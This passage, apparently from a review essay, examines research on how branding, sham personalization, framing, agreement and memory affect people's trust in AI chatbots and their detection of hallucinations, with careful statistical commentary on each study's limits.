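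The university customized the chatbot for the institution, not for each user, so this was not personalization. It is still a useful comparison because most of the changes were superficial. The university added its name, logo and colors, and showed users how much of their monthly allowance remained. ChatGPT displayed a warning below the message box that it could make mistakes, while the campus chatbot showed a warning only on its login page.

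The university also excluded conversations from model training and set the chatbot's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. Users could switch to other models, but the results were much the same among the 68 who never did.

People who used both chatbots rated them on five-point scales:

| | Campus chatbot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.60 | 3.08 |
| Hallucinations noticed | 3.23 | 3.85 |
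| Privacy concerns | 2.38 | 3.61 |
| Caution about hallucinations | 4.18 | 4.13 |
| Usefulness | 4.01 | 3.98 |

The differences in trust, hallucinations and privacy were statistically significant, and those in caution and usefulness were not.

Hannig and colleagues also tested the chatbots themselves. On 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a test designed to draw out common misconceptions, the campus chatbot gave false answers to 25 and ChatGPT to 19. The difference could be due to chance. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 7 percentage points in the campus chatbot's favor to 31 points in ChatGPT's. A second test measured how well the chatbots recognized hallucinations in 10,000 examples, which is a different skill from avoiding them. The campus chatbot was right 71.9% of the time and ChatGPT 70.1%.

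The campus chatbot's users noticed fewer hallucinations, but these tests showed no evidence that it hallucinated less. That looks like miscalibration, but its size can't be estimated from the study because users rated how far they agreed with statements about hallucinations rather than estimating an error rate. TruthfulQA's questions are also deliberately tricky, so scores on it are a poor guide to how often either chatbot was wrong in ordinary use.

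### Other reasons to prefer the campus chatbot

Some of the extra trust was probably justified, because the trust questions covered the provider's intentions and integrity as well as the chatbot's ability, and the university protected its users' conversations. The two chatbots' ratings differed most on privacy. Better privacy could explain why people trusted the campus chatbot more, but not why they noticed fewer hallucinations.

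The results count against the idea that the logo transferred people's trust in the university to its chatbot. People who trusted the university more did trust its chatbot more, but they also trusted ChatGPT more, and the gap between the two chatbots was not reliably larger for them. However, a study of 116 people could have missed a small effect.

Different tasks are a better explanation for why people noticed more hallucinations with ChatGPT. They used the campus chatbot almost entirely for study or work, but used ChatGPT for private purposes too. They were also more likely to search for information with ChatGPT (67%) than with the campus chatbot (53%), and someone who looks up facts has more chances to catch a chatbot inventing them than someone who polishes an email. The researchers asked people to consider only their academic or work use, but people may not be able to separate those memories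 from their private use. People also used ChatGPT more heavily, though the difference in noticed hallucinations remained when the researchers allowed for this.

Self-selection matters most for the result on trust. Among people who used only one of the chatbots, trust was almost the same, at 3.33 for the campus chatbot and 3.27 for ChatGPT. The campus chatbot's users still reported fewer hallucinations, at 3.40 compared with 3.75. People who used both may have kept using the campus chatbot because they already preferred it. Rating the two side by side could also have exaggerated the difference, and everyone rated the campus chatbot before ChatGPT.

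As with Gemini, a better opinion of the chatbot did not come with less reported caution. But the measure of caution combined questions about checking outside sources, rewording prompts and avoiding some tasks, and people's answers to these questions were not very consistent with each other. For both chatbots, caution had almost no correlation with trust. With ChatGPT, people who had noticed more hallucinations were more cautious (a correlation of 0.32). Noticing errors may make people careful, or careful people may find more errors.

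### Children who built chatbots to be wrong

People who build a chatbot can decide what it is for and whether it should tell the truth. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops in which 115 learners aged 8 to 18 made 119 chatbots. The learners wrote each chatbot's purpose, personality and rules, and used sliders to set how confident, transparent, formal and assertive it should sound.

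Middle-school students aged 10 to 13 built 34 chatbots about hobbies. They designed five to give wrong answers and another five to talk nonsense or go off topic. Some students still called such chatbots trustworthy. One student, who had made one chatbot to give false answers and another about science, said "they both do what they're meant to do pretty well".

A child who builds a chatbot to be wrong, and expects it to be, does not overestimate its accuracy. "Trustworthy" here means that the chatbot follows its design. When people rate how trustworthy their own AI is, as they did in the Tetris study, a high rating might therefore mean that the AI is accurate or only that it does what they wanted.

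The middle-school students may have judged their chatbots too generously even by their own standard. Ozturk and colleagues had an AI model score how closely chatbots followed their designs, on a scale from 1 to 4. Middle-school hobby chatbots averaged 2.56, while middle-school academic chatbots and both kinds of high-school chatbot averaged between 3.01 and 3.21. The hobby average combines chatbots built to be wrong with the rest.

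At least one of these students understood that sounding certain is different from being right. The student turned confidence and assertiveness "way up" on a chatbot designed to be wrong, but set confidence to medium on an academic one so that it would accept corrections. On average, elementary and middle-school students chose higher confidence settings than high-school students did. But the age groups attended different programs, so age may not explain the difference.

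### Does building a chatbot make children more skeptical?

Earlier studies of children who trained or programmed AI had mixed results. Ozturk and colleagues describe research by Druga and Ko in which children who trained their own machine-learning models became more skeptical of what devices could do. *Learning Affects Trust* (Van Brummelen, Tian and colleagues, 2022) found that when children and parents discussed changes in their trust, they most often mentioned something they had learned, such as where conversational agents get their information.

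By contrast, in *Alexa, Can I Program You?* (2021), middle- and high-school students rated Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, as more intelligent and felt closer to it after a week of programming their own agents. In *A is for Artificial Intelligence* (Williams, Park and Breazeal, 2019), younger preschoolers who trained robots came to see them as smarter than themselves, while older preschoolers came to see them as less smart.

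The findings about children who built chatbots to be wrong may be consistent with Druga and Ko's earlier study. As the children in that study became more skeptical, they also began to attribute a device's behavior to the people who programmed it. A child who thinks this way can doubt what chatbots say in general and still call her own trustworthy because it follows her instructions.

The workshops seem to have increased both caution and confidence. On five-point scales, middle-school students' awareness of hallucinations rose by 0.54 points, and their confidence that they could create a trustworthy chatbot rose by 0.96. There was no comparison group, and the surveys did not measure whether students checked their own chatbots less than other people's.

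One student's account suggests how building a chatbot could lead its builder to check its answers less. After the chatbot hallucinated a lot, the student added a rule telling it to double-check its information. The student concluded the rule had worked, partly because the reasoning displayed with the answers mentioned double-checking, although a chatbot can write that it has checked something without having done so.

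The rule may have helped, for a reason specific to the workshop. To teach students about hallucinations, the platform secretly rewrote chatbots' answers to make them wrong when the students' instructions were vague or inconsistent, and stopped once the instructions were good enough. Students could therefore see errors disappear after they added clearer rules, and might expect the same rules to work as well on an ordinary chatbot.

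## Believing that a system is personalized when it is not

The student who told a chatbot to double-check its facts might have trusted it more even if the rule had done nothing. In sham personalization, researchers create this situation deliberately by telling people that a system fits them, or by giving them controls, while the system treats everyone alike. One example is the 2007 experiment with talking heads that people wrongly thought they had chosen.

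Falsely presenting a system as personalized doesn't change its accuracy, so any rise in trust comes from users' belief that it is personalized. The rise doesn't always make them overconfident, since someone who trusted the system too little before may end up trusting it about the right amount.

### One sketch for 39 students

*The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949) describes a trick the psychologist Bertram Forer played on his introductory class. His 39 students filled in a personality test about topics like hobbies, reading and secret ambitions. A week later, he gave each student a typed sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, most of them from a newsstand astrology book.

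Before learning this, the students rated the test and the sketch from 0 to 5, and both averaged 4.3. Only one student rated the test below 4, and five rated the sketch below 4. On average, they marked 10.2 of the 13 statements as true of themselves. Psychologists now use the term "Barnum effect", after the circus owner P. T. Barnum, for people's tendency to accept vague, general statements as accurate descriptions of their own personalities.

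Many of the statements probably were accurate. "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" seemed true to 38 of the 39 students, as it would to most people. Their mistake was to treat the fit as evidence that the test worked. Probability theory gives the right size for that inference:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(statement fits | test works) / P(statement fits | test doesn't work)

A perfect test would produce a fitting statement 100% of the time, and this statement fit 97% of the class without any help from the test. A fitting statement was therefore at most 1.03 times as likely if the test worked as if it didn't. A student who gave the test a 50% chance of working should have raised that to about 51% after seeing that the statement fit. If the statement had fit only one person in ten, and a working test always produced a fitting statement, the student could have raised it to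 about 91%.

Students who accepted more statements rated the sketch higher, but they didn't reliably rate the test higher. One student accepted only 5 statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the test a 4. Forer concluded that minimal agreement was enough to win approval for the whole test. He may be right, but 38 of the 39 ratings of the test were 4 or 5, so any correlation would have been hard to detect.

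Three weeks later, Forer asked the students to recall their ratings. Of the 16 who had given the sketch a 5, half remembered giving it a lower rating. By then they knew they had been tricked and were embarrassed. Surveys that ask people how much they used to trust a chatbot could underestimate that trust for the same reason.

### What the words "for you" add

Forer had no comparison group, because every student thought the sketch was personal. *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reviews later experiments that had one. In 1972, Snyder and Larson told some people that a stock description was specifically for them and others that it was generally true of people. The first group rated it as more accurate. Several later experiments found the same, but two found no significant difference. Since the descriptions were alike, this is fairly direct evidence that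 believing in a personal fit raises perceived accuracy.

People can apparently tell that a description is generic once a question draws their attention to it. When Greene asked students directly whether a stock description captured them as unique individuals, they said it was accurate but would fit their classmates equally well.

People found a computer printout about as convincing as a handwritten profile, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on a machine's prestige. Dickson and Kelly also cite several studies in which people trusted both the test and its interpreter more after getting their results.

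The label can matter outside personality testing. In a randomized trial, a sham treatment had a stronger placebo effect when it was presented as personalised (Sandra, Olson and colleagues, 2023, *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect*). But a patient's expectations can change how a treatment makes them feel, while a traveller's expectations don't change the rule on passport validity.

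The evidence is weaker for recommendations, which are closer to what an assistant does. In *'Specially For You'*, Suwanaposee, Gutwin and colleagues (2023) looked for a Barnum effect in people's ratings of system recommendations. In Lee's (2024) thesis, *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, people rated personalized film recommendations slightly lower than unpersonalized ones, but the difference could be due to chance. One possible reason is that people can judge a film by its title and description, whatever its label.

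### Invented predictions about investing

In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) tried a trick like Forer's with an AI. They had 238 people give their time and place of birth, take a short personality test and play a ten-round investment game with $10,000 of virtual money. Each person then read three predictions about their future investing. One supposedly came from astrology, one from the personality test and one from an AI that had analysed their behaviour.

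The researchers had prepared all the predictions in advance. At random, half the participants read that they would invest rationally and earn above-average returns. The other half read that they were impulsive and would do worse than average. Participants then rated each prediction on a seven-point scale for validity (whether it was convincing and accurate), personalization, usefulness and the reliability of its source. Lee's thesis gives the averages across the three sources:

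| | Favorable prediction | Unfavorable prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | 4.89 | 3.70 |
| Personalization | 5.18 | 3.70 |
| Reliability | 4.07 | 3.32 |
| Usefulness | 4.34 | 3.61 |

People found the invented predictions convincing only when they were favorable, although Lee and colleagues conclude that people generally found them convincing. People who read unfavorable predictions rated them below 4, the midpoint of the scale, which means they leaned towards rejecting them. Even favorable predictions scored barely above the midpoint on reliability, the rating closest to trust.

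People may believe flattery more readily. If most participants played the game fairly carefully, they may also have had better grounds for accepting the favorable prediction. The predictions were fictitious in that they ignored what participants had done, but they could still have been true. Nobody checked which participants were impulsive investors, so we can't tell from the ratings how many believed a false prediction.

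People rated the astrological prediction 0.66 points less valid than the AI prediction, and the personality test prediction about as valid as the AI one. Apart from their opening lines, the three predictions made much the same claims, so most of the 0.66-point gap probably reflects what people think of astrology and AI. The experiment can't show how much believing in a personal fit contributed to the ratings, because no group learned that the text was generic.

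Some kinds of people found the AI's predictions more valid than others did:

- A typical difference in paranormal belief (one standard deviation) went with a difference of about 0.4 points, and a typical difference in attitude towards AI with about 0.35.
- Each extra point of interest in one's own investing, on a five-point scale, went with 0.27 points.
- Older and more conscientious people were less convinced.
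- Analytical thinking, familiarity with AI and self-reported gullibility had no reliable relationship with belief.

Participants answered the questions about paranormal belief and AI after reading the predictions, so a flattering prediction from an AI might have led some of them to report a better opinion of AI.

People who believed the astrological prediction also tended to believe the AI's. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that trust in AI resembles superstition. A simpler explanation is that each person read nearly the same claim three times, and anyone who thought it fit had reason to rate all three highly.

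### Feed controls that do nothing

Controls can also suggest that a system fits its user. In the forecasting experiments, letting people change a prediction by 2 percentiles was enough to attract them to the system. In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) later found that people were more satisfied with a social-media feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. The one that didn't work was a "popularity" slider that shuffled the posts at random.

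When the feed didn't match their expectations, people often blamed themselves, even if their control over it was fake. A chatbot user who blames herself for a bad answer might rewrite her instructions and keep her good opinion of the chatbot.

Vaccaro later joined a team that tested the effect again. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) report in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* that the sham slider in the earlier study had raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a seven-point scale. In the new experiment, 762 American adults browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds with a working slider, a sham slider, another button or no control. Satisfaction was similar in every group. The largest difference between two groups was about 0.13 points, and it wasn't a placebo effect because one of those groups had the working slider.

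Most people ignored the sliders. Only 28% of those with the sham one used it, which could have hidden an effect on the people who did:

average rise = share who use the slider × rise among users

Low use doesn't explain the result well. At 28% use, a 1-point rise among users would lift the average by 0.28 points. But in follow-up experiments with 123 Twitter users, people used the working slider in 64% of sessions. The same rise would then have lifted the average by 0.64 points, above the 0.43 that the researchers considered the plausible maximum.

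Using the sham slider may still have had a small effect. Hsu and colleagues estimate that it raised the chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, and people who felt more in control were more satisfied. But people chose whether to use the slider, so those who used it may have differed from those who didn't.

The team also tried to find out why a sham control might please people. To test whether people simply enjoy clicking, they gave one group a button that only swapped the first two threads in the feed. This didn't raise satisfaction, and neither did putting the feed in random order. The researchers think the most likely cause is that people expect the slider to improve their feed. They didn't ask about expectations because asking can change them, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect.

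The feed in the earlier study showed only ten posts at a time, while the feed in the later study scrolled endlessly. Moving the sham slider in the earlier one therefore gave people new posts to read, which may have been a real benefit. If so, some of the original 1-point rise wasn't a placebo effect.

### An AI that supposedly helped with word puzzles

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, tested whether a description of an AI could change people's expectations and performance. The analysis of their first experiment included 255 of the 369 participants; the others were excluded mainly because they had misunderstood the instructions. Everyone unscrambled the same 20 words in random order. One group believed the puzzles would become easier or harder depending on their mistakes. Another believed an AI was reading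 their heart rate and facial expressions through a webcam and choosing puzzles to suit them. A third group expected no help.

The group that believed in the error-based system expected to do better than the group with no help, and afterwards still thought they had. The webcam story had no reliable effect on either rating. All three groups solved about 70% of the puzzles.

People in the error-based group could have checked what they were told by watching whether an easier puzzle followed a mistake. Yet they agreed more strongly than the group with no help that the puzzles had adapted well (4.3 compared with 3.5 on a seven-point scale). Kosch and colleagues suggest this was confirmation bias, since people see an easy puzzle after a mistake as proof that the system adapts and easily forget a hard one.

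The second experiment recruited 100 people and analysed 75. Each person solved 40 puzzles with the webcam story and 40 without it, and predicted their score before each set. The solved figures below are converted from percentages:

| | Expected to solve | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 21.1 | 24.3 |
| Sham AI | 24.4 | 24.5 |

People expected the AI to add about three correct answers, but it added none, since the difference of 0.2 could easily be chance. Their predictions were still almost exactly right, on average, when they believed the AI was helping. Without it, they had underestimated their own scores by about three puzzles, and their unfounded expectation of help happened to cancel that error. Comparing only expected and actual scores would therefore suggest that the sham had improved calibration. It did make people's predictions of their own scores more accurate, but it also gave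 them a false belief about the AI.

### How far this applies to a chatbot's answers

None of these experiments asked people to accept or reject a system's answer to a factual question. Satisfaction with a feed has no correct level, so a sham slider can't make it too high, whereas a sham assistant could make people too trusting. The puzzle solvers predicted their own scores, and the AI never gave them an answer to evaluate.

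Forer's students and the investors did judge accuracy, but they were judging descriptions of themselves, a subject they knew well. The traveller who asks about passport rules can't check the answer against what she already knows. That could make her rely more on her belief that the assistant is tailored to her. Or she might realize that the rule is the same for everyone with her passport, so information about her tastes doesn't help the assistant answer.

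The students' approval of the test suggests how a personal fit could still mislead her. An assistant that remembers her allergy and her favorite authors has shown that it can store facts about her. If she concludes that it is generally competent, she is making the same kind of mistake as the students. This mistake is easy to make with real chatbots because users see only their own answers. Skjuve and colleagues point out that users may struggle to tell the changes they asked for from built-in behavior. She might credit her instructions for a careful answer that anyone would have received.

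A direct test would give two groups the same chatbot with the same planted errors, tell only one group that the chatbot had adapted to them, and compare how often each group followed the wrong answers. If each person saw one wrong answer, and the claim of personalization raised the share who followed it from 30% to 50%, the test would need about 90 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the share rose only to 35%, an effect as modest as the later feed study suggests, the test would need about 1,400 per group.

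## An assistant that framed its advice around the user's background

In most of the sham experiments, people believed a system was tailored to them when it wasn't. Real assistants do adapt their answers, though sometimes only the wording changes. An assistant that has stored the fact that its user is a nurse might explain a mortgage by comparing it to a course of treatment. The comparison may make the explanation clearer, but it adds no information about mortgages, so it gives her no reason to think the advice is more likely to be right.

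Older research on online shopping suggests that she might trust it more anyway. Komiak and Benbasat (2006), in *The Effects of Personalization and Familiarity on Trust and Adoption*, ran an experiment with two commercial recommendation agents, programs that suggest products to shoppers. They distinguished cognitive trust, or beliefs about an agent, from emotional trust, or feeling comfortable relying on it. People who found an agent more personalized had more of both and were more willing to use it.

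But the study related trust to how personalized an agent seemed. A shopper might have called an agent both personalized and trustworthy because she liked its suggestions. An agent that takes a shopper's needs into account may also make better recommendations, which would be a good reason to trust it more.

### A budget for flood barriers

*Personalized to Persuade* is by the same three researchers who used a browser extension to record how people checked a chatbot's answers. It tested the effect of changing only how an assistant presents its arguments. The 407 participants, all in the United Kingdom, first gave their occupation or field of study and their hobbies. They then read about Harborview, an invented city with worsening floods, and a proposal to build barriers that would adjust automatically when sensors predicted a change in water level. In the scenario, experts had found risks in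 the project and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services.

Participants said whether they would approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. The researchers invented the city so that nobody would start with knowledge or opinions about it.

Next, participants asked an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a set of questions. The researchers had instructed it to argue that the experts exaggerated the risks, and had written the arguments in advance, so everyone got the same ones. The assistant did not recommend a decision or openly disagree with the experts, but it ended its answers by encouraging people to reconsider the budget.

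The researchers randomly varied two features of the assistant, creating four groups of about 100 people each. For half the participants, the assistant said it would explain each point based on their background, then used analogies and terms from their work, studies or hobbies. The researchers call this "contextualization" (here, "framing"). Within each half, the assistant was warm to half the people, praising their questions and adding emojis. Everyone then decided on the budget again, updated their confidence in the experts and rated their trust in the assistant.

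People noticed the framing. When asked whether the assistant had used their background, they answered 5.6 out of 7 on average with the framing and 3.9 without it.

### The plain assistant persuaded most

The researchers measured persuasion by how far people's confidence in the experts fell:

| Average fall in confidence (points out of 100) | Neutral tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| Without framing | 11.5 | 4.0 |
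| With framing | 4.4 | 8.2 |

The neutral assistant that ignored people's backgrounds persuaded them most. After adjustment for differences between participants, framing made the neutral assistant less persuasive by 7.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 14.2). It made the warm assistant more persuasive by 4.1 points, but that difference could be due to chance. Averaged over both tones, framing had no reliable effect, so the experiment doesn't show that framing generally weakens an argument. It suggests instead that the effect depends on tone:

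difference between the two effects = (8.2 − 4.0) − (4.4 − 11.5) = 11.3 points

This difference is statistically significant (p = 0.014). But the researchers were testing how much each feature would increase persuasion and didn't predict this interaction between the two, so the result needs replication.

The researchers offer several explanations. References to people's backgrounds added about 21 words to answers but no further information about the budget, and irrelevant detail can weaken an argument. However, framing added just as many words to the warm assistant's answers without making them less persuasive. Personal references may also have seemed natural from a friendly assistant and out of place from a neutral one. The researchers didn't ask people how natural or manipulative the answers seemed, so these explanations remain untested.

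Researchers have also disagreed about whether personal information makes AI more persuasive in politics. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate political and social issues with either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given information such as a participant's age, education and political affiliation, the odds that the participant agreed more with their opponent afterwards were 81% higher than in debates between two people without such information. The paper also reported that this information made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive. An *Author Correction* (2026) withdrew that claim because of a calculation error, and reported 49% higher odds with the information than without it (95% confidence interval −3% to 128%). Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational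 artificial intelligence*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people. Without personal information, the models moved opinions by 8.5 points on a 100-point scale. Personalization added 0.43 points on average, and never more than 1 point with any method. Personal information therefore seems to help a little, but the models are persuasive without it.

### Most people changed their decision

In the flood experiment, 29% of participants rejected the budget before talking to the assistant, and 67% rejected it afterwards. Of the 291 people who first approved it, 166 (57%) switched to rejecting it, while only 11 of the 116 who first rejected it switched to approving it.

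In every group, between 54% and 60% of approvers changed their minds, and neither framing nor warmth had a detectable effect. Across both tones, 55% changed their minds with framing and 59% without it. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the counts, runs from 15 percentage points lower with framing to 8 points higher. A large increase from framing is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

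On average, people's confidence in the experts fell only from 67 to 60. Many of those who rejected the budget may therefore have decided it was too large without losing much confidence in the experts. A difference of a few points in confidence may also be too small to change a yes-or-no decision, which could explain why the groups differed in confidence but not in decisions.

The researchers conclude that people deferred to the AI over the experts even without personalization, but the design leaves other explanations open. The assistant spoke last and could answer questions, while the experts could not reply. No group heard the same arguments from a person, or decided again without hearing any, so the experiment can't show how many people changed their minds because the arguments came from an AI. Participants also had nothing to lose by making a bad decision about an invented city.

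The results also can't show whether people relied on the assistant too much. The experts and the assistant both gave opinions, and the researchers deliberately didn't designate either as correct. If the experts had been right, the 166 people who changed their minds would have made a mistake, and overreliance among the initial approvers would have been 57%. If the assistant had been right, those 166 people would have corrected a mistake, and the other 125 would have been wrong to ignore it. The experiment therefore measured deference, meaning how often people adopted the assistant's position.

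### Framing did not raise trust

The researchers adapted two trust scales from Komiak and Benbasat. Emotional trust averaged 4.5 out of 7 with framing and 4.6 without. "Competent trust" averaged 4.8 with framing and 5.0 without. Neither difference was statistically significant. Based on the reported standard errors, framing is unlikely to have raised either kind of trust by more than about 0.2 points, so this form of personalization did not have the benefit we would expect from the shopping study.

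Despite its name, the competent trust scale measured whether participants thought the assistant was honest, was unbiased and had integrity. Participants didn't rate how often the assistant was right, so the experiment didn't measure perceived accuracy.

The more people trusted the assistant's competence, the more likely they were to adopt its position. But they rated their trust after deciding, so some may have reported high trust because the assistant had convinced them.

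People who said they were more familiar with AI terms such as "hallucination" and "token" trusted the assistant's competence less, but were more likely to adopt its position. The researchers suggest that these people may have been overconfident in their ability to judge its advice. But people can say they are familiar with these terms without knowing much about AI, and other differences between people could explain both results.

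### Assistants that shared their users' opinions

Personalization can also change what an assistant argues for. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people in the United Kingdom discuss a controversial question with GPT-5 for three to five minutes. The questions included whether the rich should pay more taxes and whether space exploration is worth the money.

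Participants answered questions about their opinions and how extroverted they were. The researchers then instructed the assistant at random to argue for or against the proposal, and to be extroverted or introverted. The assistant didn't adapt to its user, so any match between them was due to chance.

People gave better ratings to assistants that shared their opinions. The table shows what the paper's regressions imply for someone whose opinion was one point from neutral, averaged over supporters and opponents:

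| | Assistant agreed | Assistant disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–5) | 3.66 | 3.13 |
| Perceived competence (1–5) | 4.08 | 3.65 |
| Perceived persuasiveness (1–5) | 3.87 | 3.35 |
| Change in opinion towards the assistant's side | 0.05 | 0.35 |

People found assistants more convincing when the assistants agreed with them, but changed their opinions more after talking to ones that disagreed. Eder and colleagues suggest that AI may be unusually good at persuading people who disagree with it.

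Regression to the mean could also explain the difference. People who give an unusually strong opinion on a questionnaire tend to give a more moderate one when they answer it again, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. Suppose every assistant moved opinions 0.20 points towards its own side, and answers also drifted 0.15 points towards neutral. The total change would be 0.05 points when the assistant agreed (0.20 − 0.15) and 0.35 when it disagreed (0.20 + 0.15), the same as in the table. The study had no group that answered the questions twice without a persuasive conversation, so it can't rule this out.

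Matching the assistant's personality to the user's did not have the same benefit. Extroverted and introverted assistants received similar trust ratings, at 3.42 and 3.37. Introverts trusted the introverted assistant less than extroverts did, the opposite of what we would expect if people preferred assistants like themselves. This may be because introverts found it harder to keep a conversation going with an assistant that was also reserved.

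In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai (2026) found that a closer personality match was associated with higher trust. In their experiment, 150 people planned a trip with an assistant that displayed five personality traits, with all five set to low, medium or high. The more closely its personality matched theirs, the better they rated it. However, people generally rated the medium assistant best. If most people's traits were also near the middle, many of the closest matches would have been with the medium assistant, which people tended to like anyway.

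### Why agreement might raise trust when framing doesn't

*Personalized to Persuade* suggests that the framing failed to raise trust because the assistant never agreed with the user. This fits the results of Eder and colleagues and perhaps those of the shopping study, where a personalized agent could match what the shopper wanted. The paper also describes an experiment in which people agreed more with an AI's advice in two of three tasks when the explanations matched their own decision criteria. In another study, people relied less on chatbots that imitated the way their social group speaks. Adapting the content of advice may therefore matter more than adapting its style.

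But the flood experiment provides some evidence against this idea. The assistant always argued that the budget was too high, so it happened to agree with the people who had already rejected the budget. Those people trusted the assistant no more than the people who had approved the budget did. They rated it slightly lower on competent trust, though the difference could be due to chance.

This is not a strong test, because people had made their decisions only minutes earlier about a city they had never heard of. Most of the initial approvers had also come to agree with the assistant by the time they rated it. People discussing taxes or free speech probably cared more about whether the assistant agreed with them. To compare agreement and framing properly, an experimenter would need to vary both in the same conversations.

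Higher trust also doesn't necessarily make people follow an assistant more. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes recent experiments in which people discussed charitable giving with an AI agent. Changing the agent's emotional language or personality changed people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations. Eder and colleagues asked people for their opinions but not for a decision, so their study can't show whether agreement makes people more likely to take an assistant's advice.

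Trusting an assistant more because it agrees with you can be reasonable. Suppose that a traveller is 80% sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question about passports. She thinks her assistant is equally likely to be a good one, which is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, which is right 60% of the time. She therefore expects it to be right 75% of the time. The chance that it agrees with her is:

good assistant: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

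poor assistant: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56

A good assistant is more likely to agree with her, because she is probably right. She should therefore raise her estimate of the assistant's accuracy to 77% if it agrees and lower that estimate to 71% if it disagrees.

This reasoning works only if the assistant reaches its answer independently. The experiment by Eder and colleagues assigned the assistant's side at random, so its agreement was no evidence of competence, but participants couldn't have known this. The same problem can arise when a profile of the user makes a model more likely to agree with her. If the traveller once told her assistant that three months' validity was enough, and it now repeats this because she said it, her estimate should stay at 75%. But if she thinks it looked up the rule, she will count her own opinion as evidence that the assistant is accurate.

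## Five days with an assistant that used what it knew about the user

People in the flood-barrier experiment had only one conversation with their assistant, so its memory of them couldn't make much difference. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a longer preregistered trial, in which 992 participants talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, for a total of 4,960 conversations. On the first day, participants described what they valued in a healthy relationship, and on the last they planned a difficult conversation they needed to have with someone.

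### Where the personal information came from

Before the trial, everyone filled in a survey that typically took 26 minutes and covered their background, personality, values, hobbies and recent life events. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots. The first was an ordinary one that began each day with no information about its user.

The second had a memory. After each day's session, a language model summarized the conversation and merged the new summary with the earlier ones. The model was instructed to be as specific as possible, for example recording that someone had fond childhood memories of eating fondue, not just that they liked it.

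The third had a profile based on the survey. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each person's answers in plain English and replaced numbers with phrases, so a score of 4 out of 5 for focus became "often stays on task". It had instructions not to guess at anything sensitive the person hadn't stated.

The researchers put the summary or profile in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. The prompt also told the model to use relevant details without saying that it had them. For example, if a user liked quiet places, the model could recommend the library as a quiet spot to study, but it shouldn't mention that it had a record of this preference.

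People noticed the personalization. At the end of the trial, they rated how personalized the chatbot seemed and how well it seemed to know them. On a seven-point scale, the memory chatbot scored 0.80 points (0.67 standard deviations) higher than the ordinary one, and the profile chatbot scored 0.94 points (0.79 standard deviations) higher. So if personalization had little effect on trust in this trial, it wasn't because people failed to notice it.

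### Ratings that rose for everyone

The table gives the main results in standard deviations. For daily measures, the last two columns compare the groups at the start of the trial. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| | Rise per session | Memory minus ordinary | Profile minus ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | 0.19* | −0.07 | 0.15 |
| Perceived competence | 0.15* | −0.04 | 0.01 |
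| Depth of the conversation | 0.12* | −0.12 | 0.01 |
| Willingness to act on its advice | 0.08* | −0.35* | −0.41* |
| Comfort asking a chatbot for advice | – | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| Regret about sharing information | – | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Creepiness | – | −0.11 | −0.04 |

Over the five days, people felt increasingly close to the chatbot and thought it was more competent, whether or not it had information about them. Perceived usefulness also rose, by 0.12 standard deviations per session, and neither kind of personalization made it rise faster. Perceived competence is the closest of these measures to perceived accuracy, but nobody estimated how often the chatbot was right.

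For the daily measures, Akbulut and colleagues divided the effects by the variation left after accounting for lasting differences between people. This makes the effects look larger than in the units used for most other experiments. Closeness rose by 0.15 points per session on a seven-point scale.

The researchers planned for 380 people per group, enough for at least a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.30 standard deviations, but ended up with about 330. Without correction for multiple tests, a simple comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations, so the trial could have missed smaller effects.

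Personalization may have led people to tell the chatbot more. An AI model counted the feelings, opinions, experiences and facts that people disclosed, and the count grew faster with the memory chatbot than with the ordinary one. It averaged 3.34 over the five days with the memory and 3.04 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction. Yet people who used the memory chatbot didn't describe their conversations as any deeper or more intimate. They may have disclosed more without realizing it, or mentioned more everyday details that didn't feel intimate.

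### Less willingness to take advice

After each session, people rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that they would act on the advice they had just received. At the start, agreement was 0.34 points lower with the memory chatbot and 0.39 points lower with the profile chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people might find it presumptuous when a chatbot seems to know them before they have built any rapport.

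That can't explain the result for the memory chatbot, which had nothing to remember on the first day. The researchers acknowledge that the difference may come from the system prompts. Both personalized chatbots had extra instructions about tailoring their answers. As printed in the paper, only their prompts also included instructions to match the user's tone and avoid catastrophizing, although the paper describes adding instructions against emotional escalation for every group. The chatbot with a full profile and the one with no information had nearly the same gap, so the wording of the instructions is a more likely cause than the profile.

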